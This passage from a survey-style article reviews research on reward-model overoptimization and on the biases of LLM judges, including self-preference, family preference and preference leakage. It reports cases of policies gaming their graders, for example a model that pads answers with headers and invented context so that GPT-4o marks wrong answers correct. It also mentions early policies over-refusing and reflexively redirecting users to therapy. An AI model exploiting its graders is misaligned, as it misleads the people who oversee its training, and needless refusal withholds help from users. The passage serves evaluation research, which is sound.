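|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, little content | 9, 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5.8 | 4 | 4.3 |
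| Real summary of the debate | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.5 |

One reward model overrates the stock phrase by enough to give it a higher mean score than the real summary. The two cautious methods score the real summary higher.

Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt and saw no overoptimization with either cautious ensemble method, but averaging the ensemble's scores led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but stopped it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to stop it, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

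*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes replacing three full reward models with one network that has three separate score outputs, which takes less compute. The single network did about as well as the three models, as measured by a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters.

These results don't show whether reward models built on the same base share mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this. They pretrained the same type of language model five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the sample of text it sees. They made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. All 25 learned from the same human preference data and were about equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind.

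The reward models disagreed much more about answers that one of them had selected. In one test, a reward model with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries of an online post, and the others scored its choice. All of the models gave an average summary a score of 0.67.

| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.88 | |
| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 0.25 |
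| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 0.53 |

A held-out grader from the same pretraining run showed less than half the gap that graders from other runs did. On conversations with an assistant, the share was about 60%. The gap didn't close with larger models. Even the graders from other runs had the same design and preference data as the grader that chose the responses, so a less closely related grader might well have shown a wider gap. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the split-half test may understate how far the policy had exploited its grader, since both of Bai's reward models came from bases trained on the same text.

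Ensembles followed the same pattern. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the starting policy's 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble of five from one pretraining run did, and 90.0% when the five came from different pretraining runs. Under reinforcement learning, the held-out score still fell in some runs, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining runs. A prompted language model that had no access to the preference data detected more of this decline than the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the training graders.

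Some habits persisted with every ensemble of reward models. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but roughly half of the answers from policies trained for helpfulness, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. Policies trained to write summaries that please readers doubled the length of their summaries and copied twice as much from the original. Policies trained to write factually consistent summaries wrote shorter ones and left out numbers so they couldn't get them wrong, and all the reward models rewarded the omission. Ensembles brought only a small improvement in this last experiment, which was the closest to a named value.

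Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about borderline answers but make the same errors about answers far from their training data, which are the answers that training moves the policy toward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for ensembles that average their members' scores. As the ensemble grows, the policy's expected gold score approaches what it would be if the policy were optimized against the average of all reward models that the same process could produce. The remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of members. The ensemble fixes the problem if that average equals the gold score, but adding members doesn't remove an error they all share, such as overrating lists.

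### How work from 2026 revises the curves

Gao's formulas describe what happened with particular training methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues work out the best that any method could do. If λ is the weight of the KL penalty, the largest possible gain in the score being optimized is

gain = λ × [ KL(trained, starting) + KL(starting, trained) ]

The second term is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, so the average is over the starting model's answers. When scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, both terms equal σ²/2λ², and the gain becomes σ × √(2 × KL). The square-root rule that Bai and Gao observed is therefore exact for normally distributed scores but only approximate for other distributions.

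Best-of-n raises the average proxy score almost as much as any policy can at the same KL. In the earlier example where quality and error both had a variance of 1, best-of-1,000 raised the score by about 4.6, and the best possible policy at the same 5.9 nats would raise it by 4.9. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also found that best-of-n came close to the limit in experiments on summarization and on safe answers to harmful prompts, while standard reinforcement learning methods fell well short. This helps explain why reinforcement learning used so much more KL than best-of-n in Gao's experiments.

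A related formula gives the gold score of a policy that was optimized for the proxy:

gold gain = Cov( gold score, e^(proxy score/λ) / average of e^(proxy score/λ) )

The second quantity is the factor by which the best policy multiplies each answer's probability, and the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. In principle, researchers can score a sample of the starting model's answers with both graders and forecast the gold curve before any training. But the estimate becomes less reliable as the penalty gets weaker, and gold scores fall when the penalty is weak. In the three-answer example of the previous section, the answer that ruins the policy makes up 1% of the starting model's output. A sample of 50 answers would miss it 60% of the time, and the forecast would then show no decline. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their estimates on the score being optimized and left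 experiments on falling gold scores to others.

Aouad and colleagues describe how gold gains depend on the amount of comparison data, a pattern Gao and colleagues had looked for but not found. Under the ceiling described earlier, the largest gold gain possible from M comparisons grows roughly as √(log M). They also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of that ceiling. To test the prediction, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they looked for the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

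For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. A curve based on √M explained 80%, and a straight line 57%. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). Only the results for larger proxies with clean labels gave statistical grounds for preferring √(log M) to log M. Under either curve, the returns to increasing M diminish very quickly.

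The result also changes how to choose a KL budget. Gao's formulas give a peak for each proxy, but only after measuring a and b. According to Aouad and colleagues, the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data would justify a budget about 6 nats larger.

The new law covers less than the old ones in two respects. First, it describes how high the gold score can get, and this ceiling levels off where Gao's curves turn downward, so the law can't predict how much damage further training would do. Second, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning. They leave that test, and one using human preferences, to future work. Their larger datasets also contained more prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so part of the benefit of more data may come from the variety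 of prompts.

### Where the artificial gold standard falls short

The gold model in these experiments is a learned model with errors of its own. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", along with their scores.

| Answers sampled (n) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
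| 100 | A tornado, at some length | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, as a weak spot that lets water through | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score makes the proxy's error about the tornado obvious. But the gold model also scores the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge, so by the experiment's standard the policy improved between the first row and the last. One riddle is little evidence about averages over many prompts, but it shows that the design can't detect the gold model's own mistakes.

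The gold model's mistakes are hard to notice because the proxies learn from its labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will learn to overrate them too, and both scores will rise as the policy's answers get longer. The experiment measures how poorly a proxy copies the gold model. In Gao's case the gold model and the proxies also came from the same GPT-3 series, and the paper lists correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real training. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model and proxies from different developers, so the models did not share a base, but the proxies still learned from the gold model's labels.

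Gao and colleagues also assumed that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Models have become far more capable since then, so the KL divergence at which a 2022 policy's gold score peaked can't be used to judge how much training is safe for a current policy.

The most serious limitation for studying values is that these gold models score general preference. A rater may prefer an answer for its accuracy, tone, length or fairness, and the reward model combines these into one number. Suppose a policy's answers on rent control become clearer and friendlier but less even-handed. If raters care more about clarity than fairness, the gold score rises along with the proxy score, and neither the gap nor the peak shows that fairness has declined.

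Bai and colleagues found a real case of this when they looked at helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In their early work, a policy's scores on harmful prompts had risen to the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests were still typical. They concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and probably undertrained for helpfulness. Many policies from that period told users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of distress.

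They traced part of the problem to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful response when they were provoking the model, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but never what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal therefore scored very well. Two reward models trained on separate halves of such data would both lack examples of thoughtful replies, and a policy that refuses everything remotely sensitive would score well on both.

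## Measurements of judges' bias toward their own and related models

Reward models built from the same pretraining run share errors, so testing one against another understates how far a policy has exploited its grader. A held-out AI judge can be related to the policy as well as to the training judge, since the policy is also a language model and often comes from the same developer. Researchers have measured how much these relationships change a judge's verdicts. A judge may favor its own answers because they are better, which makes bias hard to measure, and only the preference that quality doesn't explain counts as self-preference.

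### Recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles from two datasets. They then showed each model pairs of unlabeled summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. They asked the model which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. Because judges often favor an answer for its position, the researchers averaged the model's confidence over both orders of presentation. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

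For every pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1. As an invented example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's, then GPT-3.5 gives GPT-4's summaries only 0.4. The two judges differ by 0.3 on the same texts, so at least one of them favors itself too much, whatever the summaries' true quality.

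GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with that accuracy. When the same models were instead fine-tuned on unrelated tasks as a control, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or vowel counts, they fell on the same line.

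Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. They found that judges slightly preferred the summaries from before fine-tuning, which is evidence against one alternative explanation, that fine-tuning had made the models' summaries better and so easier to recognize. But fine-tuning also made the models generally more confident in their choices, which could push the recognition and preference scores away from 0.5 together. In a more direct test, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labeled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either one.

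### Answers that deserve to win

Tasks with checkable answers make it possible to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from the merit of those answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used math problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When exactly one of the two answers was right, a judge's choice of its own answer counted as legitimate self-preference if that answer was right and harmful self-preference if it was wrong.

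When Qwen2.5-72B, the most capable judge, preferred its own math answer, it was right about 97% of the time. Yet when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answers were seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs with exactly one right answer, the judge wrote the right answer in 960 and chose it in 941 of those. If it also chose its own answer in 34 of the other 40 pairs, it preferred its own answer 975 times and was right in 941 of those, or 97%. Despite the high average, the judge is least reliable when its own answer is wrong, which is when an independent check would be most useful.

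Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three other models as the gold grader. It measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate the panel gave them. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while the Llama judge gave them 50.0%. The panel gave them 54.5%, so by that standard both judges underrated Qwen's answers, although comparing the two judges alone would suggest that Qwen favored itself. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a self-preference of 41.7 percentage points.

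A bias that large may only mean that the judge can't tell which answer is better. If a model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it picks winners by guessing, it will choose its own answers 50% of the time and appear to have a 42-point bias. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question, and kept the opposing answer. A confused judge should choose the substitute as often as its own answer, so only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

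| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

The half-billion-parameter model was in effect choosing at random. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, and attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty doesn't explain the other 10.4%, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. In the repeat of Panickssery's study, both GPT models favored their own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries. That result depends on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were inferior. It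 also doesn't explain why fine-tuning changed self-recognition and self-preference together.

The correction left some bias that matters for testing values. It removed about 99% of the apparent bias on math problems but only 68% on questions about truthfulness, and larger Qwen models kept a clear bias on several tasks. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict had reduced harmful self-preference in the earlier work on checkable tasks, but it helped only inconsistently once the researchers applied the correction. The correction may also remove too much, because if the substitute answer comes from a model related to the judge, subtracting its score removes any family preference along with the confusion.

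Precise criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether code passed individual tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Since 97% of its verdicts were correct, this ratio is based on few errors. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics, bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication were among the most vulnerable, more than criteria about accuracy. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference on a test of instruction-following but did not eliminate it.

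### One answer, several judges

A held-out test doesn't usually have a policy grade itself, so family preference is the more common problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured it in four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own answers, only those of a relative and of other families. Each judge compared every pair of families in both orders:

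194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments

An answer earned 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is that family's average score across its comparisons. The two answers' scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

The natural way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its average support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, which left an average of 0.460 for the other three families, a difference of 0.160 that suggests a strong bias. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004 that suggests none.

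But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, and the other three judges also supported Qwen more than average (0.544) and Yi less (0.421). Awuni and colleagues therefore compare different judges' support for the same candidate family. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally. Qwen gets 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 more from its own family's judge than from the others, and Yi gets 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076 more.

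| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for other families | Naive difference | Support from the other judges | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Llama's lift uses unrounded scores.) A short calculation explains the discrepancy. Write a judge's support for a family as

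support = 0.5 + b + g

where b is how far the family stands above or below average with all four judges, and g is the extra support from this particular judge. The b terms add up to zero over the four families. The g terms add up to zero over each judge's four families and over each family's four judges. For a judge and its own family, the two measures then come to

naive difference = 4/3 × (b + g)

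corrected lift = 4/3 × g

The bias g is 0.057 for both Qwen and Yi, but the quality effect b is 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi. Quality therefore more than doubled Qwen's apparent bias and completely hid Yi's. Qwen's lift is 4g/3 because its own judge raises it by g and the other judges lower it by an average of g/3 when they give extra support to other models, mostly their own relatives.

The average lift was 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points of win rate. It stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231. Removing the Qwen judge lowered the average to 0.037. To test whether hidden differences in quality explained the lift, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their sources, and they agreed on 266. Adjusting for the verdicts they shared did not shrink the effect, but with such modest agreement, the test could have missed smaller differences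 in quality.

Position bias probably hides some family preference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the judges picked a different winner 55.4% of the time, and the Gemma judge did so 78.8% of the time. Each reversed pair counts as a tie, which cancels the position bias but also discards any real preference. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 0.211. Judges that follow position less, such as the Qwen judge, contribute far more of those pairs, so this figure isn't a better estimate of the overall lift.

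The four families date from 2024, but the same method finds a bias in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed it. The shift ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average shift was 1.26 places when the researchers removed the scoring criteria. It was 1.27 places when judges ranked both of their family's answers, but that average includes the judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate family preference.

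Simpler measures of this bias can be misleading here too. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also considered its answers the best, and it ranked them only 0.97 places higher than they did. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a 5-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher, probably because it scores all answers strictly. A study that used Terra as a held-out judge and looked only at raw scores could conclude that it was hard on its own answers. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues can show that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not which rankings are medically correct.

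Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4% for third-party answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. The baseline treats each third-party answer in a pair as the target in turn, so it corrects for how consistently a judge chooses but not for which features it prefers. Claude may have preferred some feature that its own answers lacked.

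Results on whether judges favor models from their own family are also mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher than other judges did, while the Qwen judge gave its relative a win rate 2.8 points lower. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no detectable family preference after subtracting both human ratings and those of unrelated judges. Researchers therefore can't assume a standard correction and have to measure the bias for the judges and answers they are using.

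One of these measurements directly concerns a value, the protection of children. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how models respond to situations that put children at risk, with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. A statistical model of 7,489 verdicts accounted for each judge's strictness and for which model wrote each answer. Judges were still modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from a model in their own family.

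### Text that a judge finds predictable

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, so researchers can measure how familiar the text is to a judge. In Awuni's experiment, the average log probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 50% and 25%, so text from its own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, token by token.

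Judges also tended to support whichever answer they found more predictable. Sharing a model family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of support by about 1.35 before the analysis controlled for predictability, and by 1.12 afterwards. In log-odds, the effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

This does not show that predictability causes 61% of family preference. In this kind of model, adding any strong predictor can change the other coefficients, even if it has no causal effect. Shared training might separately make an answer more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred by it. Predictable text may also be better in ways the judge is right to reward. Awuni and colleagues point out that a causal test would have to vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality fixed.

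Rewriting answers comes close to such a test. *Beyond the Surface* had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style and checked that the content changed little. The self-preference of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Hiding the models' names does little to reduce the bias. In Ansari's study, the bias was already present without names, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Current judges seem to respond to features of the text rather than to knowing who wrote it, so the self-recognition that Panickssery studied looks less essential to the bias.

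A judge's preference for a style can be mistaken for a preference for its own outputs. *Play Favorites* (2025) measures bias relative to human ratings and warns that if a judge likes long answers more than people do, and also writes long answers, the method may count this as bias toward itself. The distinction matters for explaining the judge's behavior but much less for a held-out test, because a judge that gives extra credit for length will score a policy that writes long answers too high whether or not the cause is self-preference.

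### Students of a related model

A judge can also favor a model from a different family if that model was trained on answers from the judge's own family. Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by a stronger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that the student can pick up features that the stronger model favors when judging. They trained one copy of a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 answers by GPT-4o and another on Gemini 1.5's answers to the same prompts. GPT-4o and Gemini then each compared the two students' answers.

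The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as the judge. For one student, it is

(win rate from own teacher − average win rate from both judges) / average win rate from both judges

The final score is the mean of the two students' scores. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure exceeds it by 10 points, so the student's score is 10/50, or 20%. Gemini's student gets 60% from Gemini and 40% from GPT-4o, so its score is also 20%, as is the final score. When the students are evenly matched, the final score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for either student. In that case, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student a win rate of about 62% and the other judge gives that student about 38%.

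| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The same-series test replaced the original judges with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the different-series test used the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older models were also weaker judges, and noisier verdicts would lower the score, so the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may not be due only to the more distant relationship between models.

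The score compares two judges that each favor their own student, so it can't show which one is more accurate. If a neutral judge gave both students 50%, each teacher would be off by about 12 points. Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for two different base models.

Name labels can't explain leakage, and judges' recognition of their students' answers probably can't either. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the answers did differ in detectable ways. Many of these differences were superficial. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model neutralized the answers' style, and to 9.8% when it neutralized their formatting.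 Leakage was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and was greater when judges' stated reasons concerned fairness than when they concerned completeness.

Reinforcement learning from an AI judge differs from this setup because the policy learns from the judge's verdicts rather than its writing. The closest case Li and colleagues tested was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and the judge's choice between them. The score was 5.2% with DPO, compared with 23.6% for imitation, so models evidently pick up less of a judge's taste from its verdicts than from its writing. But the DPO students trained on two fixed answers to each prompt, while a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and moving toward whatever scores well.

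### Related judges in a held-out test

A held-out judge that is related to the training judge can hide overfitting. The invented policy that learned to write "both sides have a point" got a 9 from its training judge and a 4 from a judge made by another company. A newer model in the training judge's family might share part of the weakness and give the answer a 7, which would shrink the gap from 5 points to 2. In Li's figures for evenly matched students, the win rate was about 12 points above neutral when the original teacher judged and about 4.5 points above when a judge from the same series did. These figures suggest that using the second judge to check the first would miss more than a third of the bias, though the students were trained by imitation and the fraction is likely to differ after reinforcement learning. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*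 (2026) argues that agreement between related models can't automatically count as independent verification.

A held-out judge related to the policy causes a different problem, which is that it can inflate the policy's scores even if the training judge is unrelated to the policy. Suppose a company trains a Qwen policy with a judge from another family and checks it with a Qwen judge. If a neutral judge would pass 60% of the answers, the Qwen judge might pass 67%. A constant 7-point bonus would do little harm, because the company could measure it before training and subtract it.

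The bonus won't stay constant if training changes how the policy writes. *Beyond the Surface* reports that training two models on the same data reduced the self-preference of both, so a judge's bias depends on how similar two models currently are and not just on where they came from. A policy rewarded by one family's judge may come to write in a style familiar to all the models in that family. In an invented example, three judges score the share of fair answers, which is 50% throughout training.

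| Judge | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.20 |
| Held-out judge from the same family | 0.52 | 0.70 | +0.18 |
| Held-out judge from an unrelated family | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The related judge's gap is 0.03 before training and 0.05 after. Subtracting the starting gap leaves 0.02, which looks like almost no overfitting. The same subtraction leaves the unrelated judge's full gap of 0.20. Subtracting the starting gap removes only the bias that existed before training, and here nearly all of the bias developed during training.

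Drift can also cause a false alarm. If the Qwen policy loses its family's style while learning from the other company's judge, the Qwen judge may stop giving it the 7-point bonus. The Qwen judge's scores would then fall by 7 points relative to a neutral judge's, even though the answers are as fair as before. This drop would look like the start of overoptimization to a researcher who sees only the two original judges' scores.

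Awuni's comparison can detect both kinds of drift if researchers apply it to checkpoints. Judges from several families score the same answers from the start, middle and end of training, and the researchers track how far each related judge's scores differ from those of the unrelated judges. Researchers can also measure how predictable the answers are to each judge. Rising predictability is another warning sign, because a policy's answers should become easier for a judge to predict as the policy drifts toward that judge's style. If the gap between related and unrelated judges disappears when an unrelated model rewrites all the answers in one style, style was probably responsible. The comparison would still miss any errors that judges share across families.

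A held-out judge should have no close tie to the policy, to the training judge, or to any model whose answers helped train either of them. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee this. Most developers don't disclose what they trained their models on, so that judge may have been trained on answers from the same model as the policy or the training judge.

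## Training experiments rescored by stronger judges from other families

Testing a policy on new prompts offers little protection if the training judge also grades the test. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident in one of 16 training runs, which paired four open models with four mixtures of rewards each. In that run, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters trained only on factual questions from HotpotQA and earned a reward when GPT-4o marked its answer correct against the known one. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions that no run used for training. GPT-4o marked roughly 5% of the SimpleQA answers correct for about 400 steps, then about 95% a few hundred steps later.

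A model is unlikely to pick up that many facts from unrelated questions, so Su searched its answers for the known answer or its main words. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, but only 6.7% contained the known answer. Of the 47 answers that GPT-4o accepted, about 40 did not contain it. The starting model had scored 5.3% with GPT-4o and 8.0% on the text search, so there was no sign that training had taught it new facts. (Su doesn't explain why the sample's 31.3% is so far below the 95% on the training curve.)

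Random variation in grading can't explain this. When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, at least 95% of them got the same mark every time. But the model had started adding headers, bullet points and sections labeled "Key context" to its answers, often with invented content. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers contained headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run.

To test the effect of formatting, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to other models' answers without changing what they said. The starting model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that formatting affects the score, but GPT-4o could also have added correct answers while reformatting, and Su reports no check for that. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the score rose to 20.0%, which could be due to better formatting or to the stronger model's own knowledge.

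Only one of the 16 runs went wrong in this way. The difficulty of the questions may matter, in addition to how often a policy already produces a rewarded pattern. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

Su replaced GPT-4o's long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since. But Su uses the new prompt for both training and evaluation, so a less dramatic exploit could go unnoticed. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) has the same weakness. Scores on held-out prompts rose along with the training scores, but the same judge gave both, and the researchers had no scores from other judges.

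### A panel of three judges

Su could search for known answers, but checking open-ended answers takes another grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Every run used one of two OpenAI models as the training judge, either GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run.

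Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each field. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judge, and its scores were never used in training. On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

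Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it at one checkpoint after failing it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is then

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. All three panel judges reject the first, two of them reject the second, and all three accept the others. The exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The second criterion doesn't count because one panel judge accepted it. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the measure cautious. One panel judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same developer as both training judges. If it shares one of their weaknesses, it will accept criteria that the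 other two panel judges reject, and the rate will be too low.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak training judge | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong training judge | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because the policy earns more false credits or because it has fewer real improvements left to make, so the panel's own scores help to interpret it. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept climbing. By the panel's scores, the policy kept most of its gains from the first half of training but did not improve in the second half.

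Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Gao and colleagues had also found that a larger policy did not overoptimize its reward model noticeably more than a smaller one.

HealthBench provided a further check, with different prompts, rubrics written by doctors and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The starting model scored 21.4%. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

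The panel can also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared every judge with experts' pass-or-fail labels on about 3,200 criteria in each field, scoring agreement from 0 to 100 with equal weight on passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. So when the panel rejects 15% to 28% of the strong judge's new credits, it may sometimes be wrong. The experts also labeled answers by GPT-4 models rather than the trained policies, and Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can change with the writer.

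Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the training judge had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases. A smaller model then sorted the explanations.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
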